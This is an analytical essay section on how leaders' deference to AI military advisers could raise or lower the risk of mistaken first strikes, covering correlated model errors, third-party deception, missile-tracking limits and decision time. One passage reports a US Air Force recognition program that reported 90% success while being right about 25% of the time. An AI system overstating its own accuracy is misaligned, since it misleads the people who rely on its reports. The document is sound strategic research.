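If the advisers share half of their false alarms and d is 0.5, the figures are about 0.9% and 44%. Sharing also makes it more likely that both sides strike on the same night. That happens on 0.0025% of quiet nights when errors are independent and on 0.25%, a hundred times as often, when they are fully shared.

No public data show how similar the mistakes of rival military AI advisers would be, but researchers have compared language models' mistakes on other tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company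 made more similar mistakes. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even across companies and designs. A Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

Rival governments would probably buy their advisers from different companies. These results suggest that the advisers could still make the same mistakes, and that this problem could grow as models improve.

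But the 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't estimate how many false alarms two advisers would share. That depends on how often both are wrong at once. (When the only choices are to warn or not to warn, two advisers that are both wrong always agree.) *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure closer to what is needed here. Of all the pairings in which at least one model is wrong, it counts the share in which both give the same wrong answer.

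Forecasting is even closer to the task of warning of an attack. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to give probabilities for 568 already settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 is a perfect match. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. All three models also overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. If both sides' advisers overestimated the chance of an attack in the same way, both would lean towards false alarms.

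But the 0.77 partly reflects how Spiro defines an error, as the forecast minus the outcome, which is either 0 or 1 and is the same for every model. If two forecasters always answered roughly 50%, with small random differences, both would miss by about half in the same direction on each question. Their errors would correlate almost perfectly, even though they had nothing in common except not knowing the answers.

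*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for rough numerical estimates. Across 105 pairs of small models, errors correlated at 0.83 on average, and at 0.64 to 0.67 on measures that limit the influence of extreme questions. Adjusting for the size of the right answer made little difference. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others. Similar training text or oddities in the questions could explain the correlated errors.

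None of these tests was military, and in each test every model answered the same questions. The two neighbours' advisers would each answer questions about the other side, using different sensors and probably different languages. Jensen and colleagues found that a single model may give different advice to different countries, so even two copies of one model might not warn of an attack at the same time. They could still do so if they shared a tendency to treat mobilisation as a prelude to attack, because both sides mobilise in a crisis. Human staffs may have that tendency too. Spiro found that before ChatGPT appeared, human forecasters' errors followed much the same pattern across subjects as the models' errors later did, although this is weak evidence because it covers only five subject areas.

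### How precautions become evidence

In the hypothetical crisis, each adviser interpreted the other side's protective dispersal as preparation to attack. This could happen without either system malfunctioning. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, contrasts inferring intentions from such a move with predicting where a ballistic missile will land. Software can predict the landing point well because the missile obeys physical laws.

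Weapons and sensors with both nuclear and conventional uses make an opponent's intentions harder to infer. Russia's Iskander launchers can fire missiles with either kind of warhead, and American early-warning satellites are used to detect both kinds of attack. An adviser that detects Iskanders leaving their base can't determine from this alone which kind of war the crew is preparing for. The SIPRI paper also describes a cyberattack on a space system that supports both conventional and nuclear forces. The attacker may only want an advantage in a conventional war, but the victim could respond as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack.

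Suppose a false warning reaches one leader, who disperses more missiles instead of striking. The rival's adviser treats dispersal as a sign of attack, and its false-alarm rate that night rises from 1% to 10%. With d at 0.5, the rival's chance of striking by mistake rises from 0.5% to 5%. If the rival disperses its own missiles and the first leader's adviser reacts the same way, the chance that at least one side strikes by mistake is nearly 10%. An adviser's false alarm can therefore raise the risk of war even when the leader who received it didn't defer.

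Dispersal also has a calming effect. Once the missiles have left their garrison, a surprise attack would destroy fewer of them, so the rival has less to gain from striking first and its strike threshold rises. A leader who weighed the warning would consider both effects and might well conclude that the dispersal had reduced the danger that night. If the leader deferred instead, the calming effect would matter only if the adviser's recommendation reflected it. An adviser that judged the chance of attack without considering what a strike could still achieve would raise its estimate just as a strike became less useful.

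One half of such a loop occurred in 1983. According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during the Able Archer exercise. If the United States had had an AI adviser, it might have reported this as preparation for attack.

Two AI advisers could go through many such rounds in a day. Schwartz and Horowitz cite the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading systems wiped roughly a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes. Trading programs buy and sell without human approval, whereas a person has to accept an adviser's recommendation before a missile moves. Deference removes some of the delay this causes. Staff may also approve a higher alert level far more readily than a strike, so the early rounds could pass with little scrutiny.

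An AI adviser's recommendations may become evidence of a coming attack. Suppose one country's spies learn that a neighbour's adviser has just recommended a strike. If the neighbour's leader defers to the adviser half the time, the chance of attack is at least 50%, whether or not the recommendation was a mistake. The leak would be much weaker evidence if the leader were known to question such advice.

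### Deceiving both sides at once

Two advisers that share no code, data or sensors can still fail at the same time if someone deceives them both. Cold War strategists worried about this possibility, which they called catalytic war. Schelling credits Arthur Lee Burns with exploring how a mischievous third party might start a war between two others through an act of unclear origin. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), Schelling lists mischievous attacks, false alarms and accidents as dangers that a state could better withstand with forces able to survive them.

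After the deadly clash at sea, for example, a third party might sink a patrol boat from each of the two neighbours. Each adviser would have a real attack to explain, and the other neighbour would be the obvious suspect, so the third party could deceive both advisers without breaking into either system.

Mutual deference makes such a plot more likely to succeed. If d is 0.5, a false warning in one capital has a 50% chance of causing a mistaken strike, and false warnings in both capitals raise the chance to 75%. If d is 0.1, the figures are 10% and 19%. Deceiving the second side therefore raises the risk by a larger proportion when the leaders are sceptical, though the overall risk is much lower.

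AI may also offer easier methods than sinking ships. The SIPRI paper notes that decision-support systems use open sources as well as secret ones. Rival advisers might therefore use some of the same news, social media posts and commercial satellite images, so a single set of forgeries could reach both. Rendall and colleagues expect AI as capable as people in most fields to allow widespread deception, including by third parties.

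This danger is hard to estimate. A third party would have to fool enough of each side's sensors that the deception held up when their readings were compared, and it would have to want a war whose effects might reach its own territory. It would also risk retaliation from both victims if they found out. These obstacles matter more for a forgery meant to trigger a nuclear strike than for one meant to provoke a limited conventional attack.

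### Reactions to a rival's automation

The two-sided model assumes that leaders think an attack is more likely when they know their rival relies on a machine. Schwartz and Horowitz tested people's reactions to a more extreme case, in which the machine itself launches nuclear weapons. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, and President Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. The first version of the warning doesn't mention nuclear weapons. In the second, he threatens to use at least one against NATO targets, and either he decides whether to launch or an AI system will launch automatically.

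The first survey, in September 2023, had 800 British participants. Those who read about the automated threat put the chance of Russian nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher, if NATO crossed the line, than those who read that Putin would decide. They were also more inclined to back down, with 20% strongly opposed to crossing the line, compared with 11% when Putin kept control. The description of the automated threat included a sentence stressing that a computer would make the final decision, which may have contributed to these differences. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence for a second survey of about 1,060 people.

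They then put the revised version to 117 members of the British parliament. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports that automation raised the public's belief that Russia would launch by just over 13 points and the MPs' support for backing down by nine. But on average the MPs didn't find the automated threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less certain of their estimates, since one can't reason with a computer, and that this uncertainty made some of them cautious.

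The surveys also covered accidental use, meaning a launch although NATO had not crossed the line. These results bear most directly on mutual deference, because the danger of a deferential rival is that it may strike without cause. The public thought an accident more likely when the threat was automated, but the MPs did not. If heads of government think like the MPs, they might not raise their prior for a deferential rival, even where the calculation implies they should.

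The surveys also do not show that fear of the machine would make anyone strike first. Participants could support or oppose military help for Estonia, and the Russian system in the scenario was supposed to fire only if NATO crossed a stated line, so not crossing it was an obvious way to stay safe. The neighbours in the hypothetical crisis cannot protect themselves this way, because a false alarm can occur whatever they do.

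*Algorithms and Influence* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg 2022) is more relevant because it reports survey experiments on American national-security practitioners about crises between states. According to Lin-Greenberg's summary for the Cato Institute, the use of AI by friendly forces and by rival forces each had a significant effect on the practitioners' decisions. This supports the idea that officials treat a rival differently because of its AI. But the effect could be towards restraint or towards force, so this finding alone doesn't support the claim that officials would be readier to strike.

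In wargames, players at least have to choose what to do. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran a series of them with military officers, officials and academics from around the world. Schwartz and Horowitz report that many players who could exploit a cyber weakness in the opponent's nuclear command did so during a tense crisis. In one scenario, 11% to 21% of the groups with such an exploit launched a nuclear attack.

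Those games tested cyber weaknesses, not AI advisers, so their rates can't be used to estimate d. They are still relevant to how a leader might react to learning that a rival's decisions depend on vulnerable software. The model assumes that this leader becomes more afraid, but some of Schneider's players apparently saw an opportunity. A government that could corrupt its rival's adviser might expect to delay the rival's response and strike for that reason, even without any warning.

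All of this work concerns what each side knows about its rival's AI. CSIS expects information about AI capabilities to influence how states manage escalation. Leaders would also need to know how much their counterpart trusts the AI, which is harder to find out.

### Whether known automation deters

Reliance on machines could also make war less likely. A leader who would hesitate to start a nuclear war may make an unconvincing threat, because carrying it out could be suicidal. Schwartz and Horowitz write that a computer doesn't take the consequences into account unless someone has programmed it to. They compare automation to a move in a game of chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the car makes the threat believable, because he can no longer swerve.

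The same logic can apply to defence. Schwartz and Horowitz give the example of the Soviet Perimeter system, which was meant to guarantee retaliation. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argue that the United States needs a similar system. A leader known to follow an AI adviser might deter attack in much the same way, because an aggressor that expects its preparations to trigger an immediate response can't count on surprise.

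In a game of chicken, a driver gains from throwing out the steering wheel only if the other driver keeps theirs. If both throw it out, they crash. Military automation can be safer because each side threatens to act only if the other attacks, and two such threats could coexist indefinitely if the machines never made a mistake. If they can make mistakes, each side also risks being attacked even when it has done nothing to provoke the other. Deterrence gives each side a reason not to attack, but the fear of error gives it a reason to attack first. Both reasons become stronger when each side knows that the other defers to AI.

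The earlier numbers allow a rough comparison between the risk that deference removes by deterring planned attacks and the risk of mistaken strikes that it adds. On a quiet night, the chance of a planned attack is 0.1%, so even if one leader's deference deterred such an attack completely, it would remove less risk than the 0.5% it adds. In a severe crisis, the chance of a planned attack is 5%, and halving it would remove 2.5 percentage points, which is more than deference adds. But a leader with a threshold of 0.6 who weighed the warning instead of deferring would act on it in that crisis anyway, so the rival already had that reason to hold back. Deference adds much to deterrence only if the leader would otherwise have hesitated, as a leader with a threshold of 0.9 would.

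An automatic launch system also deters a rival only if the rival believes it is automatic. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that a state would be unlikely to hand over its source code to prove this, and that states have a motive to bluff. They think a partly believed claim could still deter, with support from public statements and the rival's own intelligence. A leader's habit of deferring to an AI adviser is harder to demonstrate, because it exists only in the leader's mind, the leader can always drop it, and most leaders would deny it in public to appear in charge.

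The advantage therefore comes mainly from fully automatic retaliation, which a state can announce and perhaps partly demonstrate. An AI adviser provides much less of it when the leader officially makes every decision. The rival may still suspect that the leader will do whatever the adviser recommends, and that suspicion is enough to make the rival think an attack by mistake is more likely.

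## Weapons, time and type of strike: the conditions that matter

Two pairs of rivals could use the same AI advisers, trust them equally and still run very different risks of war. A mistaken recommendation often won't lead to war if neither side can disarm the other and both have hours to check a warning, but the same mistake could start a nuclear war if each side could lose its whole arsenal within half an hour.

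### Weapons that survive an attack

Survivable weapons raise the strike threshold (p* = L1 / L2) in two ways. The rival would retaliate with its surviving weapons, which increases L1, the loss from striking first. The state's own surviving weapons reduce L2, the loss from being struck first, because a state that can still retaliate loses less by waiting.

Suppose L2 is 100 for each of the two neighbours. If both keep missile submarines hidden at sea, L1 might be 90 and the threshold 0.9. If both keep all their missiles at a few known bases, L1 might be 30 and the threshold 0.3. With a prior of 5%, a warning from the adviser in earlier examples (h = 0.99, f = 0.01) means an 84% chance of attack, so a leader who weighed that warning would wait if the threshold was 0.9 and strike if it was 0.3. A warning justifies a strike once the prior passes about 0.4% at the lower threshold, compared with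 about 8% at the higher one. The lower threshold also falls in the range where either waiting or striking on warning can be self-consistent for both neighbours, so mutual suspicion could be enough to start a war.

For a deferential leader, the threshold makes no difference. With d at 0.5, the chance of a mistaken strike on a quiet night is 0.5% whether the threshold is 0.3 or 0.9. Submarines would restrain such a leader only if the adviser took the rival's retaliation into account before recommending a strike.

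### Do secure states take fewer risks with AI?

Horowitz argues that survivable forces also affect how states use AI, because a government that is more confident it could retaliate should be less willing to accept unreliable AI in its nuclear forces for the sake of speed. If he is right, survivable forces would lower f and d as well as raise p*, because secure states would keep more human checks.

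He presents this as a question for future evidence, and the evidence so far is mixed. The United States fits the claim, since it has secure forces and its senior officials sound unenthusiastic about AI in core nuclear tasks. France and Britain, which also have missile submarines, have said they will keep AI out of key nuclear decisions. But China has said the same, even though its submarines are unlikely to survive an attack, according to CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?*

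Russia is the hardest case because SIPRI expects large and varied arsenals to remain fairly secure, yet Russia is the country most associated with automated nuclear systems such as Perimeter and Poseidon. Horowitz attributes Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons to its weakness in conventional forces, which may make it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. He also suggests that autocratic governments may turn to machines because they distrust their soldiers. Both explanations are plausible, but three possible causes could explain almost any pattern among only nine nuclear-armed states.

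Horowitz expects vulnerable states such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan to find automation more tempting. Nazir and Imtiaz report in *The Algorithm and the Bomb* that Pakistan's government has warned the United Nations about AI in nuclear weapons systems. The warning is weak evidence against Horowitz's expectation, because a government can issue one while building such systems itself.

His claim is also about what states put into their nuclear forces. The United States is confident in its nuclear forces but still uses AI heavily in conventional targeting and planning. A president could keep AI away from nuclear missiles and still defer to it on a conventional attack.

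### Finding mobile missiles

Confidence in retaliation could weaken if AI made hidden weapons easier to find. Counterforce, an attack on the rival's weapons and command systems, has always been difficult against mobile missiles. Horowitz describes how drones could watch mobile launchers while software combined intelligence from several sources quickly enough to track them almost in real time. An attacker who could do this would face less retaliation, so its L1 and strike threshold would fall.

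The attacker would have to see the launchers, recognise them and hit them before they moved. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) examines each step. Satellites with ordinary cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, and over land these conditions occur together for about 30% of hours. Fetter and Sankaran found from weather records for 2021 that such satellites could have seen four American submarine and bomber bases at the same time for only 64 hours that year.

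Radar works at night and through cloud. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office considered radar satellites that would have cost about $1 billion each. Observing a given area 75% of the time at one-metre resolution would have taken 88 of them. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds small radar satellites for $5–10 million each. Each surveys only about a hundredth as much ground per orbit, so the saving per square kilometre is much smaller than the difference in price. But Fetter and Sankaran accept that hundreds or thousands of small radar satellites could provide persistent coverage.

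Recognising a launcher is harder. According to Fetter and Sankaran, software that mistook just 0.01% of other vehicles for launchers could produce about 100 false targets for every real one, which implies roughly a million other vehicles per launcher. If the software could rule out everything except heavy lorries, there would be fewer false targets, since the same error rate among 300,000 lorries gives 30 in total. However, the defender can disguise launchers as ordinary lorries. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a missile launcher that looked like a common articulated lorry from the outside.

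Rafael Loss and Joseph Johnson, whose argument War on the Rocks summarises, add that AI can't make up for scarce and poor data on the weapons it is meant to find. In a US Air Force test, a program performed badly on data that differed from its training data. Engineers had trained it to recognise a single missile seen from an oblique angle. When testers gave it data on several missiles seen from almost directly above, it was right about 25% of the time but reported a success rate of 90%.

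An error like this makes a first strike look safer than it is, whereas a false alarm exaggerates the chance of being attacked. Suppose the rival has 50 mobile launchers and an attacker can destroy every one it correctly identifies. A leader who believed the 90% figure would expect 5 launchers to survive, but at 25%, 37 or 38 would. The leader's threshold for striking first would be far too low, even if the estimate of the rival's intentions was perfect.

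The attacker must then hit the launchers. A long-range ballistic missile takes 20 to 40 minutes to arrive, and its warheads can't change course after release. Because a launcher may move in that time, the attacker could target every place it might have reached. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that this takes up to a dozen warheads for each launcher confined to a single road and several dozen for one that can use other roads or drive off-road. For 50 launchers, that means about 600 warheads at a dozen each and 1,800 at three dozen each.

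To succeed, a first strike would have to destroy every launcher, because a few surviving missiles could destroy several cities. If each of the 50 launchers had a 95% chance of being destroyed, independently of the others, the chance of destroying them all would be only about 8%. An even chance of destroying them all would require a 98.6% chance for each launcher.

Pimpale accepts in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that some weapons would probably survive a first strike, but argues that missile defence could stop them. He calls current defences grossly inadequate. The United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of success. If their failures are independent, six interceptors stop a warhead more than 99% of the time, so 44 could cover seven warheads. Pimpale thinks AI could cut costs enough to make thousands of ground-based interceptors and about 100,000 space-based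 ones affordable. This is a forecast about manufacturing, and such a defence would take years to build, during which the rival would see it coming.

Pimpale also points out that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison in peacetime, so tracking them matters only after an alert. AI may be most dangerous in a crisis when the launchers are preparing to leave, because an adviser can notice crews fuelling vehicles at a known base without having to follow hidden launchers across a country. Fetter and Sankaran warn that detecting such preparations could make it seem possible to destroy the missiles before they leave. For the two neighbours, the threshold might be 0.3 tonight and 0.9 tomorrow, once the rival has dispersed. A leader who thought war likely within weeks would have a reason to strike tonight even if the rival had no plan to attack first.

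Governments may also react to tracking that doesn't work. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), from the American think tank FPRI, predicts more dangerous crises and larger arsenals, because building more missiles is one way to offset better surveillance. A larger arsenal could eventually restore the confidence that surveillance had weakened, but during a crisis the rival has only the missiles it already owns and may put them on higher alert.

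The technical objections are strong enough that a leader should distrust any adviser's claim that it can find every launcher. But those objections rely on public information, and some historians argue that American intelligence tracked Soviet submarines and mobile missiles better than outsiders realised at the time.

### Finding submarines

Submarines are even harder to find. American missile submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres of ocean and stay within range of Russia. Fetter and Sankaran imagine a reliable magnetic sensor that detects a submarine five kilometres away, farther than current sensors can. With it, scanning the whole area once a day would take about 10,000 drones flying continuously. An attacker would also have to find every submarine at the same time, according to *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of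 a podcast interview.

Geography and noise make some submarines easier to find than others. Sensors could monitor narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Horowitz notes that British and Chinese submarines have to use known passages, though he doubts that anyone could yet install and power enough sensors to track them. CSIS reports that China keeps one of its six Type 094 submarines on patrol at a time and describes this class as "two magnitudes noisier" than American and Russian submarines.

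A sudden advance in science could change this. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a thought experiment in which AI has made research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. The field would then advance by a century by 2040, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines had made its first deployment. The paper gives no evidence that such a speed-up is likely. Physics also limits what faster research could achieve. A submarine's magnetic field weakens with the cube of distance, so a sensor 1,000 times more sensitive detects it only ten times as far away.

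### Minutes to decide

Even a state with secure submarines may have missiles in silos that it could lose within half an hour. The United States keeps the option of firing its silo missiles before an attack lands. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that the president would have to give the order at least nine minutes before impact. If a Russian missile passed almost directly over the American radar in Greenland, that would leave 14 minutes to decide after the radar confirmed the satellite warning.

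Hypersonic glide vehicles, which re-enter the atmosphere early and manoeuvre towards their targets, could reduce those 14 minutes to two. This is mostly because radar detects a low-flying glider about nine minutes later than a ballistic missile, though the glider also arrives three minutes sooner. These figures are for a path that favours radar detection, and on other paths there may be no time left. The problem is not imminent, because an attacker would need hundreds of these weapons to threaten America's 400 silos.

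Time matters because it allows a leader to check the warning. In an earlier example, a warning meant an 84% chance of attack, which fell to 21% if a second sensor detected nothing. A leader who has to decide before the second sensor can report must rely on the 84% estimate. Six minutes into the NORAD alarm of November 1979, satellites still hadn't confirmed any missiles. A leader with a two-minute limit would have had to decide before then.

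Fetter and Sankaran suggest that the United States might respond to glide vehicles by accepting confirmation from a second infrared satellite system instead of radar. This would save time, but the two systems could share some errors. If the second system repeated half of the first one's false alarms, its confirmation would raise the chance of attack only from 84% to about 91%. Confirmation from an independent sensor would raise it to more than 99%. (These figures assume that either sensor would detect 95% of real attacks and has an independent false-alarm rate of 1%.)

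Whether launch on warning makes sense depends on how much damage a state would avoid by firing before its missiles are hit. The earlier formula for a needless strike, N / (N + L2 − A), applies if A is the loss when the state fires before a real attack lands. With N at 90 and L2 at 100, a state that relies on silos might have an A of 60 and a threshold of 0.69. If it had enough submarines, firing early would prevent much less damage, so A might be 90 and the threshold 0.9.

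SIPRI lists Russia and the United States as states that could launch on warning within minutes. American rules require both satellites and radar to detect an attack before a launch, but Fetter and Sankaran say it is not known whether Russia requires radar confirmation. France has no such policy or capability. China and India, which promise not to use nuclear weapons first, typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime. Attaching the warheads takes time, during which someone may discover a mistake. But a frightened government could remove this protection early in a crisis by attaching them as a precaution.

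Distance also affects the time available. India and Pakistan are neighbours, so missiles fired between them would arrive sooner than missiles fired between Russia and the United States. SIPRI notes that proximity could also restrain them, since radioactive fallout might drift over the attacker's territory.

A government that fears losing its leaders in the opening minutes may give commanders launch authority beforehand, which is called pre-delegation. Horowitz worries that faster, AI-driven conventional war could encourage both pre-delegation and launch on warning. Pre-delegation increases the number of people whose deference to an AI adviser matters. Suppose five commanders each have their own adviser with a false-alarm rate of 1%, and each acts on a tenth of its warnings. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one fires by mistake on a night with no attack is about 0.5%,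 the same as for a single leader who defers half the time. But a leader who knows that commanders could retaliate without further orders has less need to act on an early warning. Commanders who can fire only after losing contact with the capital also create less risk than those who can fire at any time.

### When the first strike is conventional

An AI adviser is more likely to help start a war with aircraft and ordinary missiles than with nuclear weapons. A side usually loses less by starting a conventional war than a nuclear one, but it also usually loses less by being struck, and the threshold depends on the ratio of the two losses. A conventional strike with an L1 of 6 and an L2 of 20 has the same threshold, 0.3, as a nuclear strike with an L1 of 30 and an L2 of 100. Deference may differ more than the threshold. If people do become warier of algorithms as the stakes rise, d would be higher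 for a raid on an airfield than for a nuclear launch.

Conventional wars are also common enough to provide data. Fetter and Sankaran describe American military experiments with software that looks for signs such as invasion troops gathering near a border. Rhombus Power, an American company, sells predictions of this kind. Stanley McChrystal, a retired general who advises the company, says it predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine better than the US government did.

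The New Republic reports that about 25,000 of the 32,000 predictions Rhombus's system made in 2023 were accurate, or 78%. The system's false-alarm rate can't be calculated from this figure, because it doesn't separate warnings of attack from other predictions. A program that predicted peace every night for two quiet neighbours would be right almost every time but would miss any attack. More data should still help, though least with rare decisions by secretive leaders.

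A conventional first strike can lead to nuclear use in several ways. It may hit nuclear forces, accidentally or deliberately. Fetter and Sankaran describe a war over Taiwan in which the United States attacks Chinese regional missiles that can carry conventional or nuclear warheads. China's leaders might see this as the start of an attempt to disarm them. China might also attack American early-warning satellites to weaken regional missile defences, and Washington might think China was trying to blind it before a nuclear attack. A state that is losing a conventional war may also use nuclear weapons to stop its opponent. Horowitz replies that nuclear planners already allow for conventional defeat, so a fast defeat need not shock them, but he concedes that shared command networks weaken this argument.

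Mistaken conventional strikes could create about as much risk of nuclear war as mistaken nuclear strikes, even if few conventional wars go nuclear. Suppose mutual deference creates a 26% risk of a mistaken conventional strike over a thirty-night crisis, as in the earlier example with d at 0.5, and 2% of the resulting wars go nuclear. The risk of nuclear war from a mistaken conventional strike is then about 0.5%. If the same leaders deferred to only 1% of nuclear recommendations, the risk of a mistaken nuclear strike over the thirty nights would be about 0.6%.

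Ukraine's war with Russia suggests that the chance of such escalation may be low. According to SIPRI, Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones to hit Russian strategic bomber bases and a strategic early-warning radar. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine puts more emphasis on air and space attacks, explicitly including those by drones, as possible grounds for nuclear use, yet Russia has not responded to Ukraine's strikes with nuclear weapons. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had little reason to think the strikes were the start of a nuclear attack. Similar strikes by the United States might alarm Russia much more.

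### The attack on Iran in 2026

The New Republic credits AI-aided intelligence with helping make the opening attack on Iran, a conventional first strike, so effective. The campaign killed Iran's supreme leader and many senior officials and commanders, and severely damaged its missile production.

This is again evidence about targeting, not about advice on whether to go to war. The account doesn't help settle whether the attack was preemptive or preventive, because that depends on what leaders believed about Iran's intentions.

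AI could still have influenced the decision without advising on it. If planners believed that they could find Iran's leaders and missiles quickly, they would have expected fewer losses from starting the war (a smaller L1). The New Republic argues more broadly that AI-aided intelligence makes preemptive attacks easier. The experts interviewed by Pruet and colleagues also feared that AI would make war less politically damaging. The language model in Chupilkin's experiment favored intervention more when victory was likely. But to show that AI had this effect in Washington or Jerusalem, a historian would need planning documents or testimony that linked AI to the expected losses and those losses to the decision, and the published accounts contain neither.

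Iran also had no nuclear weapons, so the attackers did not have to fear nuclear retaliation from it. The case is therefore better evidence about AI use by a much stronger side than about AI use by two nuclear-armed rivals who fear each other.

### India and Pakistan in May 2025

India and Pakistan are closer to the two neighbours in the hypothetical crisis, since both have nuclear weapons. They fought a brief conventional conflict in May 2025. Nazir and Imtiaz report that an Indian officer acknowledged using an AI targeting system during the conflict and claimed the system was 94% accurate.

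Nazir and Imtiaz take the 94% figure to mean that about one strike in seventeen could be wrong. That follows only if 94% of the targets the system chose were genuine. If the system instead recognises 94% of real targets and wrongly flags 6% of other objects, the share of wrong strikes also depends on how common real targets are. When one object in twenty is a real target, only about 45% of the flagged objects are genuine. Under either reading, a wrong strike could hit a missile unit that also had nuclear weapons, though Nazir and Imtiaz don't report that this happened.

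AI also affected the information available during the conflict. After Indian strikes on 10 May, a fake recording of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert spread on social media, along with fabricated satellite images of destroyed airfields. Nazir and Imtiaz argue that such material could easily have prolonged the conflict and led to a nuclear confrontation. A forged alert could raise a leader's estimate of p, or use up minutes staff needed to check something else. An AI adviser that monitored social media might count the recording as a sign of attack.

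There is no public evidence that either government believed the recording or changed its plans because of it. The recording also appeared after India's strikes had begun, so it can't explain the decision to start the conflict. Nazir and Imtiaz don't claim that an AI system advised either side to attack. The conflict shows that targeting software and convincing forgeries can appear in a clash between nuclear-armed states, but not that either leader deferred to an AI system.

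Rhombus officials told Politico that the company had helped calm a flare-up between the two countries by identifying activity at Pakistani bases that observers could have mistaken for nuclear escalation. The New Republic repeats the claim but doesn't date the episode or offer independent confirmation.

### Unequal rivals

So far the two neighbours have had similar forces, but many real rivals are unevenly matched. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead in AI could undo the balance in which each superpower can destroy the other. SIPRI's researchers expect less change between the largest powers in the near term, but think the smaller arsenals of states such as India, Pakistan and North Korea may become more vulnerable.

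China falls somewhere in between. CSIS notes that China has only three early-warning satellites in orbit and argues that its new missile silos add little to its ability to retaliate unless it improves its warning system and prepares to launch under attack. Those changes would make the silo missiles more useful as a deterrent but also make a false alarm more dangerous.

The side with more vulnerable weapons may have the higher strike threshold. Suppose one neighbour has submarines and the other has a few missiles at known bases. The stronger side might lose 18 if it strikes first and 60 if its rival does, for a threshold of 0.3. The weaker side can't destroy the submarines, so it might lose 95 if it strikes first and 100 if its rival does. Its threshold is then 0.95, and it has little to gain from trying to disarm its rival. Its leaders may still adopt launch on warning or pre-delegation because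 they fear losing their only means of retaliation.

A poor warning system on one side also endangers the other. Suppose one side's adviser has a false-alarm rate of 5%, the other's has a rate of 1%, and both leaders defer to their advisers half the time. The side with the worse adviser then strikes by mistake on 2.5% of the nights when it is not under attack. If the chance of a planned attack is 0.1%, a warning to the side with the better adviser means about a 73% chance of attack, compared with 37% when both advisers had a rate of 1%. A warning to the side with the worse adviser means only about an 11% chance, because most of its warnings are false. The side with the better adviser therefore has more reason to act on a warning, even though its rival is no more hostile than before.

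The table summarizes these conditions. "Risk" means the risk that mistaken AI advice leads to a first strike, nuclear or conventional unless otherwise stated.

| Condition | How it works | Effect on risk | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides have survivable forces | Raises L1 and lowers L2, so p* rises | Lowers it if the leader or adviser weighs the losses | Strong logic; no measured values for p* |
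| Confidence in retaliation | May discourage unreliable AI, lowering f and d | Probably lowers it | Weak; few states and several competing explanations |
| AI-aided tracking of mobile missiles | Lowers L1, or makes it look lower; adds pressure to strike before dispersal | Raises it | Moderate for the technical limits; weak for leaders' reactions |
| AI-aided tracking of submarines | Would lower L1 | Little effect soon for the quietest submarines | Moderate; military capabilities are secret |
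| Short decision time | Prevents a second check, so p stays high; may raise d | Raises it | Good calculations of flight times; little evidence on heads of government |
| Launch on warning | Allows a false alarm to trigger a launch before anyone can correct it | Raises the nuclear risk | Documented postures and false alarms; no mistaken launch |
| Pre-delegated authority | Adds people who could act on bad advice, but reduces pressure on the leader | Depends on when commanders may fire | Theoretical |
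| Conventional strike | May raise d; can threaten nuclear forces or shared networks | Raises the risk of war, and indirectly of nuclear use | Documented AI targeting; no public evidence that AI advice led to a decision to attack |
| Only one side has vulnerable forces | Lowers the stronger side's p*; pushes the weaker side towards faster launch | Raises it | Mostly theoretical; some technical evidence on China |
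| Only one side has a poor warning system | Raises f on that side and the other side's prior | Raises it for both | Illustrative calculation |

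## How AI advice could make a first strike less likely

The calculations so far assumed that a leader who doesn't defer to an AI adviser won't strike first. But leaders can also start wars through their own mistakes or those of their human advisers. If an AI adviser makes fewer such mistakes, following it could prevent a first strike.

### When deference prevents mistaken strikes

Let u be the probability that an unaided leader strikes on a night when no attack is coming, having wrongly concluded that one is. "Unaided" means without AI, since the leader still has sensors, officers and intelligence reports. A leader with an AI adviser follows it with probability d and otherwise relies on unaided judgement, so the chance of a mistaken strike on a quiet night is:

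(1 − d) × u + d × f

Deference lowers this chance only if f is below u. Suppose u is 2%. If f is 1%, raising d from 0.2 to 0.8 reduces the chance from 1.8% to 1.2%. If f is 4%, the same change increases it from 2.4% to 3.6%.

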